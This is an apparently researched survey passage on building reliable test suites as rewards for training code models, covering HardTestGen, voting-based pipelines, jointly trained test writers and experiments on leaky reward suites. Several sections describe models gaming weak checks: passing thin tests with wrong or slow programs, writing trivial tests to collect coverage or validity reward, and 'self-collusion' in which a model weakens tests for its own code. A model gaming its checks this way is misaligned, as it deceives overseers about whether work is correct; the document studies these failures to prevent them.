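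### Why ask for a program instead of the inputs?

When a developer shows a model the problem and asks for test inputs, the model has to write out every number, so the inputs are short. *HARDTESTGEN*, by He and colleagues, describes a problem with a tree of up to 100,000 nodes and up to 100,000 queries. For this problem, an earlier method, SymPrompt, never produced more than 8 nodes and 3 queries. Inputs this small can expose faulty logic, but they rarely catch inefficient programs, because almost any program handles them instantly.

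The model can instead write a generator, a program that prints an input. A few lines of Python can print a list of 200,000 random numbers, and a different random seed gives another list. Generators are also more reliable. Wu and colleagues, who built X-Coder, compared the two approaches on CodeContests problems. Known correct solutions passed 77.4% of the tests when the model wrote the inputs directly, and 87.9% when it wrote generators with the help of a library for contest data.

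### HardTestGen's four kinds of input

For each problem, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the statement and a correct program, and asked for four kinds of input:

- Direct inputs: ten short inputs that imitate the examples in the statement.
- Range-based generators: a function that returns a random input within the problem's limits. It runs 20 times.
- Category generators: one function for each kind of answer, such as YES and NO, which runs ten times. These replace the range-based generator on problems that need them. In Backspace, for instance, two random strings almost always give NO, so a program that always prints NO would pass random tests. A generator for YES can choose s, replace some letters with Backspace and use whatever remains as t.
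- Generators aimed at flawed solutions: the model first describes several wrong or slow programs, then writes functions whose inputs would defeat them. Each function runs ten times.

A problem about trees shows why the last kind matters. The input is a tree with a length for every edge, and the program must add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A fast program visits each node once and adds the edge above it to its parent's distance, which takes about 100,000 steps for 100,000 nodes. A slow program walks from every node up to the root. If the generator attaches each new node to a random earlier one, the average node is about 11 edges from the root, so the slow program needs about 1.1 million steps and finishes easily. Such a generator would practically never produce a chain, in which every node but the last has one child. In a chain, the walks have lengths from 0 to 99,999 and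 add up to about 5 billion steps, so the slow program runs out of time.

A program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had the same weakness. The task was to find the longest walk to the right along a row of squares without moving to a higher square. The program started a new walk from every square. On random heights each walk ended almost at once, so the program passed both TACO's tests and the range-based ones. It failed when a generator made the heights fall steadily across 100,000 squares.

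One kind of test input can also catch mistakes that another kind misses. One Codeforces problem asks how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn n into m, with the answer −1 if this is impossible. GPT-4o's generator for the impossible category produced only pairs in which n doesn't divide m. A program that checked for this but ignored any prime factors of m/n other than 2 and 3 would pass all of these tests. Another generator, meant to defeat slow searches, paired a tiny n with an m of at least 400 million. Its tests would almost certainly catch the mistake, since 1 divides every number and most numbers that large have prime factors other than 2 and 3.

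### From inputs to finished tests

GPT-4o also writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and HardTestGen discards the inputs that fail. It then runs up to eight human solutions on the rest. If two solutions produce the same output on more than 90% of these inputs, HardTestGen keeps the inputs where they match and uses the shared outputs as the expected ones. For problems with several correct answers, GPT-4o also writes a checker to judge outputs.

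The model calls cost about $0.23 per problem, and the average problem gets 39 tests. The pipeline succeeded on 81.9% of 32,500 problems. It failed mainly because all the supposedly correct programs were wrong (6.6%), no outputs survived the agreement check (5.9%) or no input was valid (3.7%).

He and colleagues measured precision and recall in the comparison with official contest verdicts described earlier, and also on submissions by people to 800 Codeforces problems. They repeated the measurement with some kinds of input left out. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over four difficulty levels:

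| Tests | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61%, 79% | 88%, 75% | 81%, 81% |
| CodeContests | 52%, 86% | 85%, 89% | 78%, 86% |
| HardTestGen, direct inputs only | 42%, 92% | 81%, 98% | 63%, 94% |
| HardTestGen, with range-based or category generators added | 65%, 92% | 91%, 97% | 77%, 93% |
| HardTestGen, all inputs | 79%, 92% | 93%, 96% | 79%, 93% |

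Direct inputs alone gave the lowest precision. Adding the generators raised it by 12 to 37 percentage points and lowered recall by less than two. The generators aimed at flawed solutions made the most difference on level 2 problems, where they raised precision for the 7B model's programs from 53% to 95%.

On human-written programs, TACO's tests had slightly higher precision than HardTestGen's but rejected many more correct programs. HardTestGen's advantage is largest on programs from weaker models, which write slow programs more often. For the 7B model on the hardest problems, HardTestGen's precision was 56%, compared with 18% for TACO, but nearly half the programs it rewarded were still wrong. Using a stronger model to write the tests, Claude 4 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, raised precision from 84% to 93% on the hardest of 500 AtCoder problems.

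### Who checks the validator?

*AutoCode* (2025) says that validators mainly prevent false negatives (correct programs rejected), which invalid inputs can cause, and that generators mainly prevent false positives (wrong programs accepted). Invalid inputs are common without a validator. *CodeHacker* (2026) found that only 71.4% of the original CodeContests tests obeyed the rules of their problems. Among problems that don't need a checker, the valid tests accepted 99.0% of correct C++ programs but rejected only 76.3% of wrong ones. Removing invalid inputs therefore doesn't make the remaining tests better at catching wrong programs.

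*CodeContests+* also uses the validator to correct the generator. One agent writes a generator and about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and special cases. A second agent writes a validator that reports which rule an input broke and, where possible, on which line. The first agent revises its generator until every input passes. Rerunning the commands with new seeds then produces more tests with little extra work.

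A model can also get the validator wrong. *CodeContests+* runs each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which must be valid. This catches a validator that rejects valid inputs, but not one that leaves out a rule, because the samples follow every rule. For the benchmark *AetherCode* (2025), people checked the validators by hand. The generated tests still missed some wrong programs, so 67 competitive programmers wrote more tests.

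*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee that test inputs are valid. Experts wrote the input rules in a formal language for 91 problems, and a coding agent wrote them for the other 915, with expert review. A model must then write a generator and a computer-checked proof that every input the generator produces obeys the rules. This rules out invalid inputs as long as the formal rules match the problem statement, but it takes expert work and suits only problems that the proof system can handle.

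### Revising tests with known right and wrong programs

HardTestGen's model has to predict how programs will fail. Contest archives contain hundreds of real failures per problem, and *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to improve the tests. GPT-5 writes a test generator, and the resulting tests run on programs already labeled correct or incorrect. GPT-5 then receives a report of every mistake. When a wrong program passes, it looks for the kind of input that would make the program fail, and when a correct program fails, it looks for the fault in the test. It then edits the generator and its commands. The cycle repeats for at most three rounds, stopping early if the tests accept 95% of correct programs and reject 90% of wrong ones.

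Those two shares are the true positive rate, which is the same as recall, and the true negative rate. Cai and colleagues measured both on about 11 million programs:

| Tests | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+, 25 tests per problem | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+, 97 tests per problem | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| HardTestGen | 68.1% | 89.2% |
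| CodeContests-O, before revision | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O, after three revisions | 89.4% | 90.9% |

With nearly four times as many tests, CodeContests+ rejected more wrong programs but also more correct ones, since every extra test is another chance for a faulty input or a timeout. CodeContests-O did better on both measures with about 40 tests per problem. Before any revision, its tests rejected as many wrong programs as the larger version of CodeContests+, perhaps because of GPT-5 or the initial prompts. The revisions raised the true positive rate by 3.3 percentage points and the true negative rate by 1.5. The comparison also favors CodeContests-O, because the programs used to revise its tests came from the same pool as those used to score them.

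HardTestGen's 68.1% is hard to reconcile with the 93% recall that He and colleagues measured on human-written programs. Cai and colleagues suggest that its tests specialize too much in unusual cases. But a valid input with the right expected output, however unusual, can make a correct program fail only if the program runs out of time or the grader lacks a suitable checker. Running out of time is a plausible cause, since He and colleagues describe a problem on which their own tests rejected the one correct program because the inputs were close to the maximum size and the time limit was too tight for the machine.

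Even with the best rates in the table, many rewards would be wrong. Suppose 10% of a policy's programs are correct and its mistakes resemble those in the archive. About 34% of the programs that pass the original CodeContests tests would then be correct, compared with about 52% of those that pass the revised tests.

### What checkers change

One Codeforces problem asks for two different numbers between l and r such that the first divides the second. For the range 1 to 10, the reference solution might print "1 2", but "3 9" is also correct. HardTestGen's checker for this problem tests whether both numbers are in the range, whether they differ and whether one divides the other. It ignores the reference output.

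In CodeContests-O, GPT-5 writes the checker together with the generator and revises both. Cai and colleagues found that checkers raised the true positive rate of every dataset they tried and slightly lowered the true negative rate. Some of that loss is probably due to mistakes in the checkers. But exact comparison also rejects some buggy programs because they print a valid answer that differs from the expected one, such as "3 9" instead of "1 2". With a checker, these programs pass unless a test triggers their bugs.

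### When nobody has a correct program

Without a trusted solution, developers can only check untrusted programs and tests against each other. An early system, CodeT (2022), did this to choose among finished programs. It had a model write both solutions and tests, ran every solution on every test, and favored large groups of solutions that passed many of the same tests. KodCode (2025) applied a similar idea to training data, having models write the questions, solutions and tests.

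In the version of AceCoder (also from 2025) that He and colleagues reproduced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes 20 tests with expected outputs, and AceCoder drops any that another strong model's solution fails. This favors easy tests, because the model writing the tests is more likely to get the output wrong on a long input. One problem is to find the most expensive combination of a main dish and a side dish, with up to 100,000 of each and some forbidden pairs. The largest menu in AceCoder's tests had five of each, so a program that tried every pair was fast enough to pass.

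A method by He and colleagues relies on a slow correct program often being easier to write than a fast one. A model writes a solution that tries every possibility, and this solution computes the expected outputs for ten small but tricky inputs. An eleventh test uses an input of the maximum size and has no expected output, so a program passes if it prints anything within the time limit. On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder's, and both methods rejected between 2% and 3% of correct ones.

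X-Coder relies on voting. For each input $x_i$, Wu and colleagues run m candidate solutions $A^1, \dots, A^m$, usually eight, and take the most common output as the expected one:

$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[A^j(x_i) = y],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if solution j printed y and 0 otherwise. They call the whole procedure dual verification, because the next step uses these tests to check the solutions. It splits the tests at random into two halves. In the first half, each test has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 4, with the largest quarter of the input files getting 4, and each solution receives the score

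$$S_j = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{1}[A^j(x_i) = \hat{y}_i].$$

The procedure keeps a task only if the solution with the highest score also matches the most outputs in the second half of the tests, where all tests count equally. That solution becomes an example to imitate, and the first half of the tests can supply rewards. For 200,000 tasks, the procedure used 1.6 million model-written solutions and 24 million program runs.

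Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of voting on 500 TACO problems with known outputs. Voting among four solutions gave the right output for 94.4% of the tests, compared with 94.7% for eight solutions and 95.1% for sixteen. Extra solutions help little because samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. In a separate comparison using four solutions, voting was right 89.9% of the time when they all came from one model and 92.6% when they came from two model families.

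An error rate of 5% per test is serious under a binary reward. If the errors were independent, nearly two-thirds of suites with 20 tests would contain at least one and would fail a correct program. In practice the errors probably cluster on hard problems, so more suites are free of them.

In the manual check of 150 synthetic tasks, the voted outputs were correct for 87.3%. In 94% of the faulty cases, the task called for a function but specified no printed output, so the expected output was empty. A simple filter now removes these tasks. Filtering the sample would leave about one faulty task. That seems too few given the error rate on TACO, so the reviewers may have missed subtler errors.

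### How a shared mistake becomes the right answer

Suppose eight models' solutions to Backspace vote on the expected outputs. Three are correct, and five only check whether s ends with t:

| s | t | Three correct programs | Five faulty programs | Result of the vote | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES | YES | YES | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| abc | a | YES | NO | NO | YES |

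The faulty programs now match every expected output, and the correct ones fail the third test. The second half of X-Coder's procedure can't detect this, because its expected outputs come from the same vote. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts, two correct and six with the same mistake. With a binary reward, each correct attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and each faulty one +0.58, so training reinforces the mistake. The more revealing input in the third test makes the outcome worse, because without that test all eight attempts would have passed and the policy wouldn't have changed.

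### Repairing the tests of a repository

A repository task has a trusted solution, the gold patch, but models still find it hard to write good tests for it. In the hackability audit, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block wrong patches which had passed the original tests. In one run, Rajan first ran each new test on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed, which means they would have rejected the correct fix. Rajan examined six failing tests from another run and found a specific bug in each. One expected Django's `escape()` to decode HTML symbols, when it is meant to encode them.

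A model judge didn't catch these errors reliably. In the run without the gold-patch check, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests. Rajan ran the tests on the gold patch and the wrong patches, and confirmed only one repair. Over four runs, running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, and only 31 were correct. In 14 of the other 30, the test failed on the gold patch, and in 16 it passed on both the gold patch and the wrong one.

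Each new test should therefore run on both a right and a wrong program before anyone trains on it:

| Right program | Wrong program | What to do with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Keep it |
| Passes | Passes | Drop it or try again, because it doesn't catch this mistake |
| Fails | Fails | Reject it, because it blocks correct work |
| Fails | Passes | Reject it, because it rewards the mistake |

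The rule is practical at scale. Rajan later confirmed 324 wrong fixes among the SWE-smith training rollouts. For 290 of them, the pipeline produced a test that the reference solution passed and the wrong fix failed.

Even a test that meets both conditions can be too strict, for instance if it requires a function name that only the gold patch uses. Running it on several independent correct solutions would expose this, but a repository task usually has only one.

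## Can a model be trained to write tests?

Pipelines such as HardTestGen prompt an existing model to write tests. A developer can also train a model to write them, using the same kind of reinforcement learning used to train models to program. The model writes tests, a sandbox runs them on several programs, and a formula converts the results into a reward.

### What should the reward measure?

A useful test passes on correct programs and fails on wrong ones. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, reward both in their method, UTRL. The test writer produces n tests for a problem. Those that a reference solution passes are valid, and their number is v. A second model writes N programs, and d of them fail at least one valid test. The reward is

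$$r = \lambda\,\frac{d}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{v}{\max(n, \tau)},$$

where λ sets the balance between the two parts and τ is the minimum number of tests the developer wants. In the paper's example, three of five tests are valid, and they catch four of six programs. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 5, the reward would be 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.63.

Without the validity check, a test writer could wrongly give NO as the answer for "ababa" and "ba" in the Backspace problem. Every correct program would fail this test, so the test would earn full reward. Without the first part of the formula, the writer could test only whether "a" can become "a", which almost any wrong program answers correctly. The minimum τ prevents a single trivial test from earning full marks for validity, but a longer list of trivial tests still can.

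*Code-A1* trains a test writer with a similar formula and measures the effect of removing either part. It scores the test writer by multiplying the share of its tests that are correct by the share of inserted bugs they catch. With equal weight on both parts, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 7.14%. With no weight on validity, it scored 3.94%, barely more than the 3.63% it scored before training. With all the weight on validity, its tests became trivial and the programs received inflated rewards.

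Two other measures don't need a collection of wrong programs. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. It takes little compute but is easy to exploit. For example, the line `assert can_type(s, t) is not None` runs the Backspace function but accepts both True and False. Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing a plus with a minus. The mutation score is the share of these altered programs that fail the tests. Simple edits don't resemble every human mistake, so *TestSmith* adds bugs written by a language model, including boundary errors and missing cases.

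### CURE: one model for code and tests

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trains a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the method, CURE, generates 16 programs and 16 tests and runs every program on every test. It needs some trusted tests for each problem, but no reference solution. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes all of them.

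The reward for a generated test depends on how well it helps to rank a correct program above a wrong one. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is right. CURE assumes that a correct program passes every right test and fails every faulty one. A wrong program passes a right test with probability $p_{01}$ and a faulty test with probability $p_{00}$. A test therefore puts the correct program ahead with probability $p_u(1-p_{01})$ and the wrong one ahead with probability $(1-p_u)p_{00}$. The correct program's average lead per test is

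$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

If μ is positive, enough independent tests will almost certainly put the correct program ahead. With m tests, the chance that they don't is at most $e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. This bound is loose. For μ = 0.5, it guarantees only a 39% chance of success with 16 tests, and guaranteeing a 95% chance takes 96 tests.

CURE then estimates μ for each test. If all the correct programs pass, it sets $p_u$ to 1, and μ becomes the share of wrong programs that fail. If any correct program fails, it sets $p_u$ to 0, and μ becomes minus the share of wrong programs that pass. Multiplying by the number of wrong programs gives the reward:

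$$R = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail}, & \text{if every correct program passes,} \\ -(\text{number of wrong programs that pass}), & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three of eight Backspace programs are correct and the other five only check whether s ends with t:

| Generated test | Three correct programs | Five wrong programs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "abc", "a", expects YES | Pass | Fail | +5 |
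| "ababa", "ba", expects YES | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| "ababa", "ba", expects NO | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| "abc", "a", expects NO | Fail | Pass | −5 |

A test that accepts everything and a test that rejects everything both earn 0, because neither changes the ranking.

Wang and colleagues trained on 4,500 CodeContests problems. The table averages their results over five benchmarks. "Best of 16" means that the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, then submits the program that passes the most tests:

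| Starting model | Correct tests | Correct programs, one attempt | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

The tests improved far more than the programs. For the reasoning model, test accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, while the best-of-16 score rose by less than two. The derived reward also did better than a simpler one that only checked whether all correct programs passed. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests with the simpler reward and 36.5% with the derived one, which is still high for a single test. The published examples are arrays of four to ten numbers, too small to catch slow programs.

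### Training the test writer as an opponent

CURE's test writer doesn't see the programs it tests. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bug it can miss. The task is to find how far each street lantern must shine to light a whole street. One program checks the gaps between lanterns and the right end of the street, but not the left end. A test writer that reads the code can expose this bug by putting the lanterns at positions 8 and 9 on a street of length 10. The correct answer is 8, but the program prints 1.

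A model that reads its own programs when writing tests for them can make the tests trivial, because the reward for passing them offsets the penalty for weak testing. *Code-A1* calls this self-collusion and trains two separate models with opposing rewards to prevent it. The test writer reads each program and gets a higher reward when the program fails, while the code writer gets a higher reward when it passes. A list of previously failed tests stops the code writer from forgetting old fixes.

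With 1.5-billion-parameter models, *Code-A1*'s code writer averaged 56.95% on three benchmarks. The average was 56.23% with human-written tests as the reward, and 55.88% when a single model wrote both the code and the tests without basing the tests on the code. *Code-A1*'s average fell to 55.00% when its test writer couldn't see the programs. At 7 billion parameters, the three main methods scored within 0.4 points of each other.

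UTRL also uses two models, but its test writer sees only the problem. Tests that Qwen3-4B wrote after training improved the choice among finished programs 3.1 times as much as tests it wrote before training. They were also better than tests by GPT-4.1.

### When tests and programs share a mistake

Joint training can settle on a shared mistake, as a vote can. If the programs and the tests both assume that t must be the ending of s, the programs pass and the rewards don't correct either model. Giving the two models opposing rewards doesn't solve this, because without an outside check the test writer can earn reward by producing false expected outputs.

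In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by training without any reference. A model wrote test inputs, and each program's reward was the share of inputs on which it printed the most common output. Among programs that agreed with the majority on every input, 44% of Qwen3-4B's and 52% of Qwen3-8B's were still wrong. Using agreement directly as the reward raised the 4B model's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 26.0% to 27.8% but lowered its pass@16 from 34.4% to 30.9%.

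Disagreement with the majority was more informative, since about 92% of the 4B model's programs that matched the majority on at most half the inputs were wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore penalized unpopular programs without rewarding popular ones, and limited how random the model's output could become. This raised pass@1 to 36.7% and pass@16 to 46.3%.

The main joint methods avoid shared mistakes by keeping an outside reference. UTRL, *Code-A1* and Tang and colleagues' method use a correct program, and CURE uses trusted tests. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) also notes that UTRL still depends on reference programs, although it needs no human-written tests.

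A test's reward depends on the choice of reference. If CURE's trusted tests for Backspace were only the four examples in the problem statement, all eight programs in the table would count as correct, and the test that expects YES for "abc" and "a" would get no reward. With a correct reference solution, UTRL would reward the same test for catching five incorrect programs.

### Searching for an input that separates two programs

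*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Agentic Verifier, which receives a problem and two programs and looks for a valid input on which their outputs differ. It doesn't have to predict the right output. Over several turns, it can run the programs and use the results to revise its guess about where one of them might fail. It then writes a generator that produces the input. The reward is 1 if the outputs differ, 0 if they match and −1 if the input is invalid.

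The verifier is a 30-billion-parameter model. It first imitated about 60,000 successful searches by a larger model and then trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 tasks. To choose among finished programs, Ma and colleagues run all of them on the inputs it finds. On each input, the programs with the most common output get a vote, and the program with the most votes wins. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct when Qwen3-30B wrote 64 programs per problem:

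| Benchmark | Program picked at random | Vote on random inputs | Vote on the verifier's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| Codeforces | 33.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

Random inputs from model-written generators provide more than half of the gain on every benchmark. Both methods used 512 inputs per problem, but the verifier presumably takes much more compute because it searches over several turns for each input.

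The inputs may be more valuable for repairing test suites. In one case, two programs passed all of a benchmark's tests but printed different answers, 159 and 167, for an input the verifier found. The second program broke a rule of the problem. Such an input could become a permanent test if a trusted solution supplied the correct output.

### Rewarding coverage and inserted bugs

CVeDRL, by Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trains a test writer with only 0.6 billion parameters. Its basic reward gave too little incentive to reach rare branches, so Shi and colleagues made the last few branches worth more. Let c be the share of branches that a test covers, and let D, between 0 and 1, be the difficulty of the program. D comes from the program's text and combines the complexity of its operations with how hard it would be to maintain. For a test in the right format, the execution reward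 is

$$r = \begin{cases} -2, & \text{if the test crashes,} \\ -2 + D, & \text{if its expected output is wrong,} \\ (1+D)\,\dfrac{e^{\alpha c}-1}{e^{\alpha}-1}, & \text{if it passes.} \end{cases}$$

The constant α controls how steeply the reward rises with coverage. With α = 3, raising coverage from 90% to 100% adds 0.27 before the difficulty bonus, compared with 0.10 under a linear reward.

Shi and colleagues report that CVeDRL's pass rate is up to 29% higher than GPT-3.5's and its branch coverage up to 15% higher. CVeDRL also generates text over 20 times as fast as CodeRM, an earlier test-writing model. GPT-3.5 is a weak baseline by 2026, however. The reward formula also has no term for catching wrong programs, so a test can earn full reward by running every branch while checking almost nothing.

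*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) leaves coverage out of the reward for this reason. Its model reads a correct function and writes a whole test suite in one reply. The suite's reward is 0.2 times the share of tests that the function passes plus 0.8 times the mutation score. A suite gets a bonus if no other attempt in the group beats it on quality or size without being worse on the other.

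Ordinary GRPO would give every test in the suite the same advantage, even if only one test caught any bugs. Ockhamareto credits each test with the bugs it is the first to catch. Suppose three tests are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 of 100 bugs. Their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, with a mean of 0.14. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by a weight of 0.5 gives +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. The algorithm adds each amount to the advantage of the tokens in the corresponding test.

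Huang and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen3.5-4B on 2,126 Python functions, using at most five tests from each suite:

| Training | Mutation score | Tests per suite | Tests that the correct function passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 2.5 | 27.6% |
| GRPO with the basic suite reward | 18.9% | 3.4 | 42.0% |
| MIST-RL, which writes one test at a time | 31.3% | 4.7 | 72.7% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 2.6 | 68.8% |

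The advantage also holds for human mistakes. On CodeContests, Ockhamareto's tests caught 44.6% of real wrong submissions, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL's. But its tests are less often valid, perhaps because validity has a weight of only 0.2. For real software projects, correct code passed 57.6% of Ockhamareto's tests and 85.0% of MIST-RL's.

### Predicting the result without running the test

Mutation testing is slow because every test may have to run on hundreds of altered programs. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict from the text alone whether a new test will run correctly, increase coverage and catch more inserted bugs. A 22-billion-parameter version evaluated all the samples in under three hours, while building and running them took several days.

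The loss of accuracy is large. The best version, with 7 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 0.69 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On newer projects, its scores for the three predictions ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, depending on the programming language. Its errors can also cancel out in an average. It predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests were useful, close to the 36% found by execution. But it predicted 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where the true figure was 7%.

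Bruches and colleagues didn't try the model as a reward in reinforcement learning. Like other learned judges, it would be safer as a first filter that picks the most promising tests to execute.

### Choosing programs and training them

Most of the gains from trained test writers come from using their tests to choose among finished programs, which is easier than supplying a training reward. A faulty test that rejects every program doesn't change their ranking, but under a binary reward it gives every attempt 0, so there is no update. A consistent error in the tests also affects training repeatedly, whereas a bad choice affects only one answer.

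CURE used trusted tests to reward its programs, so its improvement in single attempts isn't evidence that generated tests work as a reward. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for 150 steps with rewards from tests written by the trained 4B model. The 14B model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. The 4B model had itself learned from trusted tests, so the experiment shows that its skill at writing tests can help train another model, but not that training can do without trusted tests altogether.

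*Code-A1* made a similar comparison with fixed test suites. The 1.5B code model started at 51.21%. It reached 55.40% with tests from an untrained test writer, 56.23% with human-written tests and 56.75% with tests from the trained writer. The half-point lead over human-written tests could be chance, but the trained writer at least matched them. UTRL's code writer likewise did about as well as one trained on human-written tests, although UTRL first used a reference solution to remove invalid tests.

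## Do more accurate tests produce better models?

Training can still work when some rewards are wrong, because the policy learns from many attempts at many problems. More accurate tests therefore don't guarantee a noticeably better model, and finding out how much they help takes experiments.

The ideal experiment trains two copies of a model on the same problems, with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps, and varies only the tests that supply the reward. A separate, trusted test suite then scores both copies on many new problems, so that neither gets credit for passing weak tests. The experimenters also repeat each run with several random seeds, because one run can score higher than another by chance.

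### Contest problems

He and colleagues came close to this design. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that have both TACO and HardTestGen tests, using GRPO and a binary reward each time. From the first 100 steps of each run, they took the saved version with the best validation reward and had it write C++ programs for 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Tests used in training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
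|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTestGen | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Only the tests differed, but 105 problems are too few for a firm conclusion. The pass@10 scores correspond to 59, 60 and 68 problems, so HardTestGen's lead over TACO is eight problems. The strength of that evidence depends on how many problems only one of the two models solved. If the HardTestGen model solved eight that the TACO model missed, and missed none that the TACO model solved, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. If those counts were 12 and 4, the figure would be about 8%. At pass@1, the gap between the two trained models is fewer than three problems. Each score also comes from a single training run, and a larger evaluation wouldn't show how much scores vary between runs.

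Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that a difference of about a point may be noise. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate its own solutions to 4,989 problems. Pass@1 was 36.0% after training on solutions that passed HardTestGen's tests, 34.0% on solutions that failed and 32.8% on a random mixture. The mixture contained some correct solutions, so it should have done at least as well as the failed solutions alone.

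HardTestGen's tests had both higher precision and higher recall than TACO's, so we can't tell from the comparison which improvement mattered. The ScaleBox experiment, which found a gain of one to two points, mainly changed the false negatives. Cai and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with their revised tests improved Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench by 9.52%, and conclude that test quality matters more than quantity. But the 9.52% includes whatever the model would have learned from training with the older tests, so it doesn't measure the effect of better tests alone.

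### Repository tasks

The strongest evidence for better tests comes from repository tasks. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE that had passed the usual fail-to-pass check. For 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for these tasks, requiring that the gold patch still pass and that every new check follow from the issue or the project's established public behavior.

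They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. They evaluated both models on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each. The model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every step they compared. It reached 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other model never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. The model scored about 47% before training, so the original tests produced much of the improvement even though they were known to accept wrong patches.

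Judged by training reward, the model trained with the original tests seemed to have mastered more tasks, but it did worse on new ones. The system retired a task once all eight attempts in a group passed. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests but only 29.0% with the stronger ones. This rule may have widened the gap on new tasks, because a weak test could end practice on a task that the model hadn't learned to solve.

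The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary training for two other reasons. Liu and colleagues note that most of their comparisons use a single seed, and every task in this comparison had a known weakness, whereas most tasks in the original pool did not. In three training collections, Rajan judged only 2.3% to 6.9% of the rewarded patches to be wrong fixes, so strengthening all the tests in a typical collection would probably help less.

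Liu and colleagues also compared training on 7,500 tasks that passed a stricter review with training on 7,500 that failed it. The approved tasks produced the better model at all five points of comparison. The two sets contained different tasks, and the team had rewritten some of the approved issues, so the result reflects the quality of whole tasks and not just their tests.

### An experiment that found almost no difference

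Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made the most statistically careful comparison and found almost no benefit from more accurate tests. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, publishing the plan before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or only the extra tests from MBPP+ (about 105 per problem). Each version ran for 400 steps with five seeds.

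Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 new problems. The models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The interval excludes a loss of 1.5 points, which Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss, but it includes losses of up to 0.42 points. Two other models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within the 1.5-point limit.

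The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the extra tests, and training reward was 8.37 points higher than with the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, unusual conventions or resource limits. So only about 7% of the rewarded programs were confirmed to be wrong, and the run with the extra tests also had errors.

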